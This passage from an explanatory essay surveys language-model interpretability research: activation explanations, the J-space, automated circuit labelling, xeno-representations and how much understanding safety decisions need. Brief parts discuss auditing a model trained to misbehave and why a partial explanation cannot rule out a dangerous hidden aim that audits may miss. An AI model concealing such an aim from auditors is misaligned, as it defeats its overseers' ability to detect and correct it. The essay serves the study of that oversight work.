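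The descriptions can still be useful when researchers know what they should find. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data. In other audits, the researchers used independent methods to support the tool's findings. The tool is harder to judge on a model whose faults nobody knows in advance.

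In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for activity that makes particular words more likely later on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the patterns they found the *J-space*, which contains what the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

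The J-space covers only a small part of the network's activity. The company Apolo reports on its blog that it accounts for a few per cent of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they change from one text to another. The figure is second-hand, but Anthropic also says that J-space patterns are smaller than other representations and play no part in most of what the model does. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced abilities.

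A few per cent may be the part that matters most for some questions, just as the ink on a printed page carries the text but covers little of the paper. But the J-space by definition contains only what a model can put into words, so a researcher who reads all of it will learn nothing about the other steps that affect the answer.

### Can people check explanations that a machine wrote?

People can't label a large model's features by hand. Someone who labelled one feature a minute for eight hours a day would need 171 years to label the 30 million features in Haiku's replacement model. Thousands of people could share the work, but a feature's role depends on the features around it, so labels made in small independent tasks would miss much of that role.

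*ADAG* automates the work that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. The program traces a circuit, groups its features and has a language model describe what activates each group and how the group affects the output. *ADAG* compares these descriptions with human ones on the Dallas circuit, using the best of 20 attempts by the language model. It then runs the whole process on a larger set of questions about capitals. People had already worked out the main steps, so they could check whether the program's results were broadly right.

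A person can check the description of an unfamiliar circuit by testing what it predicts. If a feature is correctly labelled as representing Texas, it should respond to new sentences about Texas and not to most others. Suppressing it should change answers that depend on Texas. These tests are much quicker than writing the label, and they work even if the labelling program explains its own reasoning inaccurately.

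People can test only a sample of the 30 million feature labels. If someone tests 300 labels chosen at random and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one label in 100 is wrong. Up to 300,000 labels could still be wrong. That many errors would hardly matter to someone who wants a general idea of how the model works, but someone looking for a particular feature could miss it because its label is wrong.

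### Representations that people have no name for

A label can also be wrong because no existing word fits. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They call these *xeno-representations*.

Researchers may be able to locate a representation in a neural network without being able to say what it means. Suppose that a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that doesn't end on the chord listeners expect, an exception that reverses a legal rule, and a late instruction that changes what a program does. "Something turns out differently from what one expected" roughly describes these cases, but the feature may track something more exact. Researchers could record when it is active, strengthen or suppress it, and predict the effects without finding a phrase that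 fits.

The adding network illustrates this distinction well. A person who knew no trigonometry could discover which parts of the network mattered by removing them, and still have no idea what those parts did. After a trigonometry course, the same person might understand them. A representation that seems alien to one researcher may likewise be familiar to another, or become familiar to the same researcher within a year.

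Pierucci and colleagues also offer an explanation for why interpretability researchers keep finding familiar ideas. Researchers often choose a concept and then search for it. To find where a model represents refusal, for example, they sort its answers into refusals and other responses and look for a difference in the activations. This kind of search can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. Even when a method needs no labels at the start, researchers usually consider it successful if people can label what it finds.

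This criticism applies to methods that start from a chosen concept, but less so to circuit tracing. The replacement model learns its features without a list of human concepts, and Lindsey and colleagues chose the method partly to avoid guessing the concepts in advance. The study of AlphaZero's chess also began with patterns in the network and only afterwards tested whether grandmasters could learn them. Selection can still occur later, because researchers publish the circuits they managed to interpret. Some of the activity in Haiku also remained in *error nodes*, which represent what the replacement model failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. These nodes might contain xeno-representations, but they might also contain familiar ideas that the tool handled badly.

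### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical argument that a network has more properties than there are descriptions. They define a *property* as any division of the network's possible internal states into those that have it and those that don't. A network with three possible states would have eight properties, because each state can either have a property or lack it.

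In the idealised case, a network has infinitely many possible states. We can list all finite descriptions of sets of states, shortest first, and pair each with a different state. We can then define a new property that includes the first state if and only if the first description leaves it out, the second state if and only if the second description leaves it out, and so on. This property differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description in the list picks it out.

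Real networks have finitely many states, so every property can be described. But very few properties have a short description, as with strings of bits. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties, far more than there are texts of 100 characters.

A row of ten light switches also has 1,024 states and exactly as many properties, so having that many properties is not evidence of alien ideas. Almost all of the properties are arbitrary sets of states that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses a xeno-representation.

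Any property that a real network computes has a finite description, which consists of the network's weights and instructions for where to look. Some properties have no finite description, but no real network computes them, so counting them can't show that people are unable to understand networks. The important question is whether people can understand the descriptions of the properties that networks do compute.

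Pierucci and colleagues outline experiments that could provide better evidence. Researchers would look for a structure that appears in many contexts and has specific effects when they change it, but for which no label works reliably. They would need to test those effects because a feature can match a recognisable pattern in the text without affecting the computation much, as Menon and colleagues found in experiments with formal languages.

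People might fail to name even a strong candidate because the tool had mixed several familiar ideas together, because nobody had yet thought of the right concept, or because no human ever could. Only the last would be cognitive closure, and all three would look the same for a long time. The lack of a name doesn't prove that people can't learn a concept, since the grandmasters got better at using a chess pattern that nobody could state.

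### When part of an explanation is enough

Optimists reply that people rarely need to explain a whole network, because they usually want to answer a particular question. Lillicrap and Kording note that nobody can track every atom in a gas, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict a great deal about it. They think a rough model of how the brain controls eye movements might be useful in a similar way. But they warn against taking the comparison too far, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be different and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

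Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to judge how much understanding is enough, starting from the decision someone has to make, such as whether a robot manufacturer should let an AI system write its software. The explanation may contain simplifications that are strictly false if they are true enough for that decision. The person responsible has to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case for safety, reason from it, and predict what would follow from a change. They also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

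This is a demanding version of the test for explaining, and a person could pass it without knowing what most of the weights do. When Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional company, it exposed gaps in the safety case. They have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers.

A partial explanation of a network can be enough to establish that something is present. When researchers replaced Texas with California inside Haiku, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the state to find the capital, whatever the unexplained parts of the network do. But a partial explanation can't establish that a network has no hidden aim, because the aim could be in the parts that remain unexplained.

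Suppose auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and their tools would find such an aim a quarter of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7 per cent. If the tools would find such an aim 99 times in 100, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method might catch some problems by luck, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss the computation that mattered.
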